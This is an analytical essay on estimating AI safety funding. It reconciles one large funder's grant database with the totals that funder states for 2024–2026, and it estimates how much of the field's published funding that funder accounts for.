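Subtracting one series from the other suggests the opposite. If technical safety received $46 million in 2024, the other $122 million went to security and fieldbuilding. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that information security, such as protecting AI models from theft, had lacked a clear owner among the staff in recent years, so it is unlikely to have received much of the $122 million. That would leave around $100 million for fieldbuilding that year, although the capacity building programme, which also covered biosecurity, had given a little over $500 million in total by July 2025. A growing programme could have given that much in a year, but the figure is easier to explain if it also includes some governance grants.

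Epoch AI's funding is a likely example. Berger described Epoch's work in 2025 as part of the governance and policy team's portfolio, which included tracking trends in AI. Coefficient Giving later used its $68 million renewal for Epoch to illustrate how fast its AI giving was growing. The series may well include research like Epoch's and exclude at least some policy advocacy, but that is a guess. An analyst can't get a total for AI policy from these figures.

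### Why the difference can change sign

A database total can differ from a stated total in two ways. The analyst may count grants that the organisation doesn't (E, for extra), and the organisation may count grants that the analyst doesn't (M, for missing):

database total − stated total = E − M

A database total misses grants that the organisation counts in its own figure if they were entered late, not published or filed under a label other than AI. It can also include grants that the organisation's figure leaves out, such as grants for causes other than AI, or policy grants if the organisation excludes them. If the database and the organisation assign the same grant to different years, the database total will be too low in one year and too high in the other by the amount of that grant.

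A narrow filter misses many grants that the organisation counts and includes few that it doesn't, so the database total falls below the organisation's stated total. A wide filter can push the database total above it. The 2024 total came from a narrow filter and the 2025 total from a wide one, which is enough to explain why the first was below the organisation's figure and the second above it.

Outsiders can see only the net difference. For example, the $49 million excess in 2025 could come from $60 million in extra grants and $11 million in missing ones, or from $149 million in extra grants and $100 million in missing ones. The totals would differ by the same amount in both cases, but they would have much less money in common in the second.

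### 2024: a narrow filter and an early count

Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* gives the best-documented database total for 2024, $28 million, and links to his categorised list of grants. Coefficient Giving later stated a total of $168 million, which is $140 million higher. Most of that difference, $122 million, is because Barnes measured technical safety, while the stated total also covers security and fieldbuilding.

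His filter for the AI label would have missed a lot of this other work even if he had wanted to include it. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach in AI safety research and governance, and its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists $2,381,609 for two rounds of the MATS research training programme. Open Philanthropy awarded both grants in spring 2024 and filed them under capacity building. With ARENA's renewal that July, they total about $4.5 million, less than 4 per cent of the $122 million. Labels probably account for much of the rest too, but confirming this would take a full list of capacity building grants for 2024.

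The other $18 million is the difference between two totals for technical safety, $28 million and $46 million. Differences in scope should matter much less here, so the more likely causes are the two months left in the year and the delay in publishing grants. Scaling Barnes's count from ten months to twelve, as he seems to have done for his own projection, gives $33.6 million, which leaves $12.4 million of the difference to explain.

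A single grant could account for nearly all of the difference. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* reproduces a database entry, dated June 2024, for a $12 million grant that FAR AI would use to make its own grants for technical safety research. The entry lists AI as the focus area, so it belonged in Barnes's selection. But Barnes found only about $9 million for everything except evaluations, less than this grant alone. Open Philanthropy either had not published the entry by October or had first listed a smaller amount.

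| Technical safety in 2024 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Barnes's count in October | 28.0 |
| Two more months at the same rate | 5.6 |
| The grant to FAR AI | 12.0 |
| Sum | 45.6 |
| Stated total | 46 |

The match is probably partly luck. Grants don't arrive at an even rate, and Barnes counted some forecasting and fieldbuilding that the stated total may exclude. Berger first put the 2024 total at "roughly $50 million", then gave it as $46 million a year later. Even so, ordinary delay seems enough to explain the shortfall in technical grants, without assuming that Open Philanthropy permanently left many of them off the list.

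The missing grants also affected Barnes's finding that 68 per cent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks. Berger reported that the technical team had spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). That is 54 per cent of $46 million. Barnes's category was broader, so the share for all evaluations could be higher. Evaluations probably took more than half of the technical money in 2024, but by a smaller margin than the October list suggested.

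A database total could also omit grants funded by other donors. Berger said the database generally left them out because Open Philanthropy didn't want to take undue credit for them or cause confusion with Good Ventures' grants. He considered the database "almost totally redundant" with Good Ventures' own list and was already thinking of retiring it.

Other donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, but probably little of it was for AI. The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which fights lead poisoning, had alone raised $104 million, some of it from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's recommendations to individual donors came to tens of millions of dollars, spread across nearly all of its causes. The AI part of those recommendations could explain some of the $18 million difference in technical grants, but it can't explain most of the $122 million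 difference. If the stated totals also leave out other donors' grants, it explains none of either difference. Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether they do.

### 2025: a wide filter and a later count

For 2025, the funder bulletin's author added up 226 public grants in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund and got about $400 million, 14 per cent more than the stated $351 million. If the author rounded to the nearest $10 million, the excess is between $44 million and $54 million. If the author rounded to the nearest $100 million, the true sum could be as low as $350 million and there might be no excess.

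If the excess is real, delay and non-disclosure can't have caused it, because they only lower a database total. They would increase the amount left to explain. For example, if $20 million in AI grants never reached the public lists, the extra grants in the bulletin's count would have to total $69 million instead of $49 million. Delay should matter less than it did for Barnes, because the bulletin's count dates from mid-2026, at least six months after the last grants of 2025.

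The GCR Opportunities Fund's grants for causes other than AI could explain the excess, though it seems more likely that they explain only part of it. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $62,000 to update and teach two courses on existential risk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and such courses need not be mainly about AI. The grants listed for the fund total a little over $400 million over its entire history, or about $40 million a year if the list covers roughly a decade. To explain the whole excess, the fund's grants for other causes in 2025 would have to exceed its average annual total for all causes. That is possible, since the organisation's giving grew by over half in 2025.

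The AI fund's list includes policy grants, so they could explain the rest of the excess if the stated total excludes them. This is modest evidence for the narrower reading of "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". If the stated total already included all policy grants, grants for other causes would have to account for nearly all of the excess and also offset any unpublished AI grants.

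Grant dates could make the bulletin's total higher or lower than the organisation's. If staff approved a grant in December 2024 but dated its public entry January 2025, the organisation might count the money in 2024, while the bulletin would count it in 2025. A few large grants around the new year could move tens of millions of dollars this way, and similar delays at the end of 2025 could offset the difference.

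Another possible cause is the move from one database to separate fund lists in November 2025. The old database generally left out other donors' grants, but several donors can now pay into the same fund. If the new lists include grants that those donors paid for and the stated total doesn't, that would also make the bulletin's count higher. Both totals would probably still leave out some of the other donors' money. By October 2025 the organisation was advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety, and in policy it typically helped donors with their own giving instead of pooling their money. Some policy groups, such as those on the political right, benefit from having identifiable funders who fit their politics.

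Regranting shouldn't contribute to the difference, because both totals cover only Coefficient Giving's own grants.

The increase from Barnes's $28 million for 2024 to the bulletin's $400 million for 2025 would be fourteenfold. According to the stated totals, giving for technical safety rose 3.4-fold, and giving in the wider series roughly doubled.

### More than 200 technical grants among 226 entries

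Berger reported that technical safety giving had grown from $46 million to $157 million "across more than 200 grants". If all of these grants date from 2025 and each has its own public entry, at most 25 of the bulletin's 226 entries would be left for governance, capacity building and everything in the GCR Opportunities Fund.

The amounts make this very unlikely. The technical grants total $157 million, so the other 25 entries would have to total $243 million, an average of $9.7 million each. The average for all 226 entries is about $1.8 million. Even if the non-technical entries averaged $3 million, there would be about 81 of them and only 145 technical ones.

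One of several ways to reconcile the two counts is to read Berger's sentence as saying that the 200 grants cover both years. The average technical grant would then be about $1 million, and perhaps about 150 of the grants could fall in 2025, which would bring the counts close to matching.

Grouped entries would also help explain the difference. Open Philanthropy's May 2024 entry for MATS covers two grants, as does its entry for Global Shield. If the bulletin's figure is a count of entries and Berger's is a count of separate awards, 200 awards could appear as far fewer than 200 entries.

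Some small grants may also have no public entry. Open Philanthropy expected to spend at least $40 million through its 2025 call for technical proposals, which covered 21 research areas. The grants on offer ranged from "rapid funding for API credits", which pay for researchers' use of AI models, to seed money for new organisations. A call like this could easily produce dozens of small grants. If 60 of them were missing and they averaged $50,000, the database total would be only $3 million too low.

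### The running counts on the website

The running totals on Open Philanthropy's web page for its AI focus area are another check on the database. An older version of the page, apparently from 2024, listed "240+" grants and "$370+ million". In early 2025, the page listed "310+" grants and "$450+ million". The AI fund's page listed "480+" grants by March 2026.

Between the first two versions, the focus area gained about 70 grants and $80 million. If the older version dates from around the start of 2024, $80 million is roughly the database total for the AI label in 2024, including policy. That is less than half of the $168 million in the wider stated series, which again suggests that the label left out a lot of fieldbuilding. If the older version is from later in 2024, the increase covers only part of the year and the two figures aren't comparable.

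The early 2025 figure of $450 million is also about a third higher than the $336 million in the funding overview updated in January 2025, though both count the same funder's grants at almost the same time. The overview's total may be based partly on older data or on a narrower selection of grants, so $450 million is probably the better lower limit for what Open Philanthropy had given under the AI label by then.

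The increase from "310+" to "480+" entries is another reason to doubt that every technical grant has its own entry. The AI fund gained only about 170 entries in roughly a year, including governance and AI capacity building as well as technical research. That is too few to include more than 200 technical grants from 2025, unless Coefficient Giving removed or merged older entries at the same time.

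The AI fund took over many capacity building grants in November 2025, which should have raised its grant count by far more than one year's new grants. Its count rose from "310+" to "480+", an increase of about 170. The bulletin's count for 2025 is 226 grants. If about 170 of those went into the AI fund and the other 56 into the GCR Opportunities Fund, new grants alone would explain the whole increase, and none of it would come from the older capacity building grants that moved. The "310+" and "480+" therefore probably count different things, and subtracting one from the other gives only a rough idea of how many grants the organisation made in between.

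### What to make of the 2026 figures

The total for 2026 is partly a forecast. In March Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes a lot of staff time at first and brings results later. By September Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 total. It committed more than a third of that in August.

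The recent commitments to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI come to about $298 million. Coefficient Giving doesn't say when it approved each one, but if it approved all three in August, they made up 85 per cent of that month's $352 million.

A public list downloaded in autumn 2026 is likely to miss much of this money. The organisation has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. But faster approval doesn't necessarily lead to faster publication, especially if staff or grantees want to announce a large grant before it appears in the database.

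August 2026 will be a useful test of how complete the lists are, because the stated total is large and covers a single month. Most entries should appear within a few months, so by mid-2027 the grants dated August 2026 should add up to about $352 million. A total of $200 million would suggest that large grants were still missing or had different dates. An analyst could look for the grants that Coefficient Giving has named, starting with the $160 million for Resolution.

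### Whether the stated totals are a better standard

The organisation's stated totals avoid the problems of missing entries, vague titles and inconsistent labels. They are a better starting point for working out how much it committed in 2024 or 2025 than Barnes's early count or the bulletin's sum of two whole funds.

Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can check its own figures, because it has published neither a list of the grants behind them nor an audit. For example, its figure for technical safety in 2024 changed from roughly $50 million to $46 million. The change may just be rounding, or staff may have moved a $4 million grant to another category. A reader with an itemised list could find out in a few minutes.

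Itemised entries contain errors too, but readers can find them. Open Philanthropy lists a grant to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub as £298,384, or about $589,903. That implies an exchange rate of almost two dollars to the pound, when other entries for British grantees used between 1.23 and 1.30. Staff changed the amount in May 2025 and probably updated the dollar figure but not the pound figure. A similar error in the spreadsheet behind the $351 million could go unnoticed by outsiders even if it were ten or a hundred times as large.

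Relying on announcements can also lead to counting the same money twice, as Redwood Research's funding shows. The $36 million grant that Stan reported is about half of the $70 million two-year recommendation that Coefficient Giving described within days, so it could be one year of the same grant. It could also be an earlier grant. Adding the two gives $106 million, which is $36 million too high if they are the same money.

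The stated totals are also commitments, so they don't show how much grantees received in a year. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Tuna and Moskovitz's donations at more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, across all causes. Berger's totals for 2025 imply that Good Ventures supplied roughly $800 million of what Coefficient Giving directed. The fiscal year may not match the calendar year, and neither number is exact. But one would expect a gap in this direction when a funder is approving more multi-year grants, because approvals come before most of the payments. If AI grants follow the same pattern, AI safety organisations received less than $351 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025.

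The technical series is more dependable than the wider one. It covers one team's grants, Berger gave nearly the same 2024 total in two successive letters, and the public entries add up to about the same amount. The wider series is harder to use because it is unclear how it treats policy, but it can still give a fair idea of growth if Coefficient Giving used the same definition in 2024 and 2025. If so, giving for everything in the series except technical safety grew by about 60 per cent, from $122 million in 2024 to $194 million in 2025.

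Coefficient Giving could make the wider series much easier to check without revealing any sensitive grants. It would only need to list the public grants it counted for each year and give one combined amount for the unpublished ones.

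## Why one funder's records dominate published estimates

Most estimates of total AI safety spending use Open Philanthropy's grants as their largest component, so errors in its totals carry over into estimates for the whole field. Open Philanthropy may simply have given most of the money, in which case the estimates are probably a fair picture of the field. But if its grants dominate because it published better records than other donors, the estimates understate the field's total funding and overstate Open Philanthropy's share.

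### Size and visibility

Some funders in the 2026 funder bulletin help separate the two explanations. Manifund, a crowdfunding platform that makes everything public, made 234 grants in 2025, eight more than the bulletin counts for Coefficient Giving. Those grants came to only about $6 million, so publishing a lot of grants isn't enough to dominate a total.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, but the bulletin's source is a post by a member of Longview's staff. An analyst can add the $60 million to a total but can't use the post to sort the money by subject or find out how much went to other funds for regranting.

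Coefficient Giving is large and fairly open about its grants. The bulletin has grant counts for only three other funders, which together gave about $51 million. It lists only an overall amount for the remaining $103 million, which is two-thirds of the giving by funders other than Coefficient Giving.

There is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was in fact a large funder. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement gave $416 million a year across all causes around 2019, of which about $260 million, or 63 per cent, came from Open Philanthropy. Much of the rest came from donors who followed GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell also publishes detailed figures, so better records alone can't explain Open Philanthropy's lead.

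Open Philanthropy's lead in AI safety was smaller in some years. For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Open Philanthropy gave 57 per cent of the three funders' total. Adding the survey's estimates for academic research and individual donors reduces its share to 49 per cent, and adding the companies' safety teams reduces it to 37 per cent. These shares could be too low, because the $46 million may leave out a lot of capacity building.

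### How few billionaires list their grants

The best evidence that visibility helps explain this dominance comes from reporting on other billionaires. Kavate (2024), in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*, sorts wealthy donors into six groups by how much they disclose. He puts Good Ventures in the most open group, along with the Gates Foundation, George Soros' Open Society Foundations, the Walton Family Foundation and the Heising-Simons Foundation.

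Many other funders publish much less than Open Philanthropy. Michael Bloomberg's philanthropic operation issues a lot of press releases but has no public list of grants. In 2022 it distributed $1.7 billion, of which only $977 million appeared in his foundation's tax return. Larry Page's foundation has recently sent 99 per cent of its grants to donor-advised funds, which don't have to disclose where each donor's money goes next. Someone adding up grants for any cause could miss a great deal of money from donors like these.

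Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to publishing grants, since Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, lists his in a Google spreadsheet. Funders can also stop publishing at any time. Laura and John Arnold's organisation took its database offline, and a spokesperson said that few people had used it.

Kavate's article is a classification based on years of reporting, not a survey, so it doesn't show what percentage of billionaires keep a grants database. He also concentrates on climate funders, though some of the same families fund AI safety. Kavate says Eric and Wendy Schmidt's family foundation has no grants database. The couple also fund Schmidt Sciences, a separate organisation that gave about $10 million for AI safety in 2025.

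Good Ventures may not belong entirely in the most open group. Kavate puts donors who publish a list of grants but give through companies or donor-advised funds in a separate group, because outsiders can't check those lists against tax returns. For some years, a donor-advised fund paid for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended, so readers had to trust that part of the list, though it was far more useful than no list.

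### The estimates from 2017 to 2020

The earliest detailed estimate, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), didn't depend on the database. It adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce the risk of human extinction, or something comparably bad, from superintelligent machines. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two organisations. By 2016 it was $6.56 million, with more than 50 organisations involved.

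This method counts money when recipients do the work. For the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research grants, the estimate assumes that researchers spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. Open Philanthropy's contribution therefore adds nothing to the field's 2015 spending, although the database records all of it under 2015. The Centre for Effective Altruism also lists a research centre at Oxford only under its host institute, even though Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for it through the Future of Life Institute. Counting the money at its final destination avoids most double counting, but some may remain, according to the post.

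The post forecasts $10.5 million for 2017, while *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the same forecast as about $9 million. The post's pie chart includes a guess of $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs training in reasoning, but other parts of the post leave it out. Subtracting it gives $9.5 million, so the lower figure may come from one of the post's other charts.

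Counting grants instead of budgets changes the total by much more than the difference between $9 million and $10.5 million. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants to OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute alone total more than three times the forecast for the entire field. The Centre for Effective Altruism made its forecast in February and counted only OpenAI's safety staff, equivalent to about one full-time researcher at the end of 2016. Even a perfect forecast by this method would have included only a fraction of the OpenAI grant.

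The estimate of about $40 million for 2019 is the first in this series to rely mainly on the database. 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because the organisation often made grants lasting three years or more and its yearly totals were uneven. The averaging explains how the estimate could be lower than that year's $55 million grant for CSET.

Two grants probably make up most of 80,000 Hours' AI estimate of $40 million a year. Averaged over three years, the CSET grant contributes $18.3 million a year and the OpenAI grant $10 million. If 80,000 Hours counted both in full, they account for 71 per cent of the total, leaving less than $12 million a year for Open Philanthropy's other AI grants and all money from other donors.

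80,000 Hours guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to AI, other long-term risks and building the effective altruism movement. The author roughly tallied the medium-sized donors they knew about, rounded up a little, then divided the money between causes by impression. The published table doesn't show how much of the $30 million went to AI, but if it were much more than a third, almost nothing would be left for Open Philanthropy's smaller AI grants. 80,000 Hours called its estimates extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved.

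Toby Ord's range for 2020 is even harder to check. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* that $10 million to $50 million went towards reducing AI risk that year. The survey doesn't give the basis for his estimate, so it's unclear whether he used the database. Because the book came out in 2020, he can't have counted the whole year's grants.

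These estimates also differ in what they count. The Centre for Effective Altruism includes researchers at companies, while 80,000 Hours includes only donors who give explicitly as part of the effective altruism movement. The apparent rise from $10.5 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019 is therefore weak evidence of growth, especially since the $40 million is partly an average of grants from 2017.

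### Old figures in newer estimates

Some later figures probably repeat earlier estimates, though they look new. The simplest case is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which reproduces the Centre for Effective Altruism's post nearly three weeks after it first appeared. Someone who found both could easily mistake them for two separate estimates of $10.5 million.

80,000 Hours' figure for 2020 may also be reused. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) writes that around $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI that year. In his summary, he explains how he estimated the number of people in the field and the amount spent on advancing AI, but gives no similar calculation for the $50 million. The number matches the top of Ord's range for the same year. That could be a coincidence, but a new count would probably have come with a short explanation.

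One of Hilton's comparisons seems to come from an older version. In a footnote, he writes that even $1 billion a year on advancing AI would be around 100 times the amount spent on reducing the risks. That implies about $10 million in spending on risk reduction, which is close to the estimates for 2017. With $50 million, the ratio would be only 20.

Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* attributes to 80,000 Hours both a $9 million spending figure and the claim that developing AI gets over 100 times as much money. Most likely, 80,000 Hours updated the amount but not the ratio. It kept the $50 million figure for 2020 even when it later raised its estimate of the number of people working on the problem from about 300 to about 400.

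*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and the bulletin each counted grants afresh, but both start with the same funder's published entries, so any grant missing from those entries would affect both counts. Agreement between them would be good evidence that the analysts added correctly, but weak evidence that the list was complete.

Reused estimates can also go out of date quickly. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) reuses an estimate of just over $100 million for the whole field in 2024. That is well below the $168 million that Coefficient Giving later stated for its own giving that year.

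### The share in 2025 and 2026

Readers can calculate Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding from the bulletin's table. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column describes the evidence where the bulletin gives it.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Public grants for 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Staff member's post; half-year increase, doubled |
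| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from announced grants and plans |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Job advertisement for 2026 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 | Announced range of $20 million to $40 million for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Announced programme; estimate for 2026 |
| AISTOF | 10 | – | $30 million raised over three years |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | Half-year total for 2026, doubled |
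| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Plan to increase $400,000 in grants tenfold |
| LTFF | 3 | – | Estimate without a recent payout report |
| **Total** | **554** | **1,780** | |

Coefficient Giving's share is 72 per cent for 2025 ($400 million of $554 million) and 56 per cent for 2026 ($1,000 million of $1,780 million). Using its stated total of $351 million for 2025 instead of the bulletin's $400 million would reduce the amount by 12 per cent but lower the share only to 70 per cent.

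The expected fall to 56 per cent depends mostly on uncertain estimates for two funders, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Together they account for 86 per cent of the expected growth among funders other than Coefficient Giving. The bulletin's estimate for Longview is double the $177 million increase shown on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June 2026. Its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is based on $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion across all the foundation's causes, which include life sciences and the economic effects of AI.

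If Longview directed no more money after June and the OpenAI Foundation's AI grants stopped at $130 million, the total would fall to $1,487 million and Coefficient Giving's share would be 67 per cent. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much of the apparent diversification hasn't happened yet. The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving is also a forecast, so its share could instead turn out to be lower than 56 per cent.

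Some money may appear in the table twice because some funders give to or through others. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and began making grants in 2026. AISTOF, a fund with several donors, makes some of its grants through Manifund, and LTFF is helping to fund Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking programme. Counting each dollar once, under the first funder in the table to grant it, would slightly raise Coefficient Giving's share. For example, removing $10 million from the other rows for 2025 would raise it from 72 to 74 per cent.

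Dustin Moskovitz is also one of the initial donors to Lightcone Commons. If his contribution doesn't go through Coefficient Giving, the table lists it under another funder, which makes the field look less dependent on his money than it is.

The table has no row for the Future of Life Institute or Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund. It also leaves out gifts from individual donors unless the money passes through one of the listed funders. Government grants and companies' spending on their own safety teams are missing too, but a total for philanthropy should exclude those anyway. The blank cells for AISTOF and LTFF in 2026 may leave that year's total slightly too low, because both may still make grants.

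### How much could other donors be hiding?

The missing rows make Coefficient Giving's measured share too high. Let *A* be its giving, *B* the other funders' recorded giving, and *p* the fraction of other funders' giving that the table records. If *A* is correct, then:

true share = A / (A + B/p)

For 2025, *A* is $400 million and *B* is $154 million. The table shows what happens if the bulletin has missed some of the other donors' money.

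| Fraction of other donors' money recorded | Their actual giving | Coefficient Giving's true share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $154 million | 72% |
| 75% | $205 million | 66% |
| 50% | $308 million | 56% |
| 38.5% | $400 million | 50% |
| 25% | $616 million | 39% |

Coefficient Giving's share would fall to half only if other donors had given another $246 million, which is more than the bulletin found from all of them combined. That much hidden money is possible but seems unlikely, because organisations usually know who their large donors are and some publish the names. Even if its share were 39 per cent, Coefficient Giving would still be the largest funder unless a single hidden donor had given more than $400 million.

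So Coefficient Giving probably dominates the 2025 total mainly because of its size. The visibility of its records better explains why they dominate more detailed work, such as estimates of how much goes to evaluations or training. An analyst can add Longview's $60 million to a total, but can't divide it between subjects from that single figure.

A very large donation can still change which funder ranks first. The chart in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* omits a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. That is almost twice the $336 million the survey counts for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, so including it would make Open Philanthropy a distant second for the whole period.

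Leaving the donation out makes sense if the chart is meant to approximate spending on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute makes grants itself, so the donation resembles money going into a foundation more than a grant to a research group. A reader of the survey guessed that the institute would spend well under $30 million in 2024. But the chart doesn't measure spending consistently, because it counts Open Philanthropy's five-year grants in full when Open Philanthropy approves them. A better chart would include the institute's grants in the years it made them.

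### How an error in the largest row affects the total

Let *s* be a funder's share of the total and *e* the proportional error in its amount. If everything else is correct:

error in the total = s × e

A 10 per cent error in Coefficient Giving's 2025 amount would change the field's total by $40 million, or 7.2 per cent. The same percentage error for Longview would change it by $6 million, or about 1 per cent. In 2026, a 10 per cent error for Coefficient Giving would be $100 million, but it would change the total by only 5.6 per cent because Coefficient Giving's expected share is smaller.

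The bulletin's count and the stated total for Coefficient Giving differ by $49 million. Using $351 million instead of $400 million lowers Coefficient Giving's amount by 12 per cent and the field's total by 9 per cent, from $554 million to $505 million. The difference is larger than the $29 million that Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Manifund and LTFF gave combined. Working out which figure to use for Coefficient Giving would therefore improve the total more than perfect research on those four funders.

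The largest row can dominate the uncertainty even if it is the best documented. Suppose that Coefficient Giving's amount is typically wrong by 15 per cent and every other amount by 50 per cent, and that the errors are independent. They combine as follows, where *a* is each funder's amount:

typical error in the total = √Σ(a × e)²

The error in Coefficient Giving's figure is $60 million. The other funders' errors partly cancel, so together they come to only about $39 million. The combined error is about $71 million, or 13 per cent of the total. If the other funders' errors all ran in the same direction, as could happen if none of them had published their latest grants, they would add up to $77 million, more than Coefficient Giving's.

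### Is it reasonable to rely on this source?

For a rough total, I would argue that an analyst has little choice but to start with Coefficient Giving's grants.

Open Philanthropy has been the largest known source of AI safety funding in most years since 2019, and readers can check each entry in its grants database. An estimate can usually omit a small funder with little effect on the total, but without Open Philanthropy's grants it would miss most of the money.

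Some arguments also don't need a precise spending total. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* discusses a calculation by the economist Charles I. Jones, who concludes that the United States should spend between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year on AI safety. Even if the field actually spent $200 million a year instead of $100 million, Jones's lower figure would still be 1,450 times as large. A better count of grants wouldn't settle disputes about his calculation.

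Other comparisons are much more sensitive to errors. 80,000 Hours estimates annual spending at $40 million for AI and $41 million for biosecurity. A 5 per cent error in either figure could reverse their order, which might change the choice of a donor who wants to support the more neglected cause. That donor might also care about one part of AI safety, where a single missing grant can matter far more than it does for the whole field.

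Relying on one funder can also give a misleading picture of what the field does. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and some think tanks outside the United States avoid American money so they don't appear influenced by it. The priorities of Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. An analyst who treats Coefficient Giving's grants as a sample of the field would probably underestimate such work.

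Analysts can add SFF's published grants, as *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* does. This helps account for Tallinn's giving, but not for giving by funders that release only totals. The problem may get worse. In 2025, the four funders with grant counts in the bulletin provided 81 per cent of the money. If only those four publish individual grants in 2026, and the bulletin's forecasts are right, those grants will cover 59 per cent of the money.

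The database is a particularly poor guide to the field's early years. It omits the $1.75 million spent in 2014 because Open Philanthropy had not yet made an AI grant. A chart based only on the database would suggest that AI safety funding began in 2015, but researchers at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were already working on the problem by then.

The best independent check would be to add up what recipients spend, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did in 2017. Doing this for every organisation would take much longer now, but an analyst could start with the largest ones and ask each how much of its income came from Coefficient Giving. The sample would need to include organisations from other funders' lists, because a sample drawn only from Coefficient Giving's grantees would exaggerate Coefficient Giving's share.
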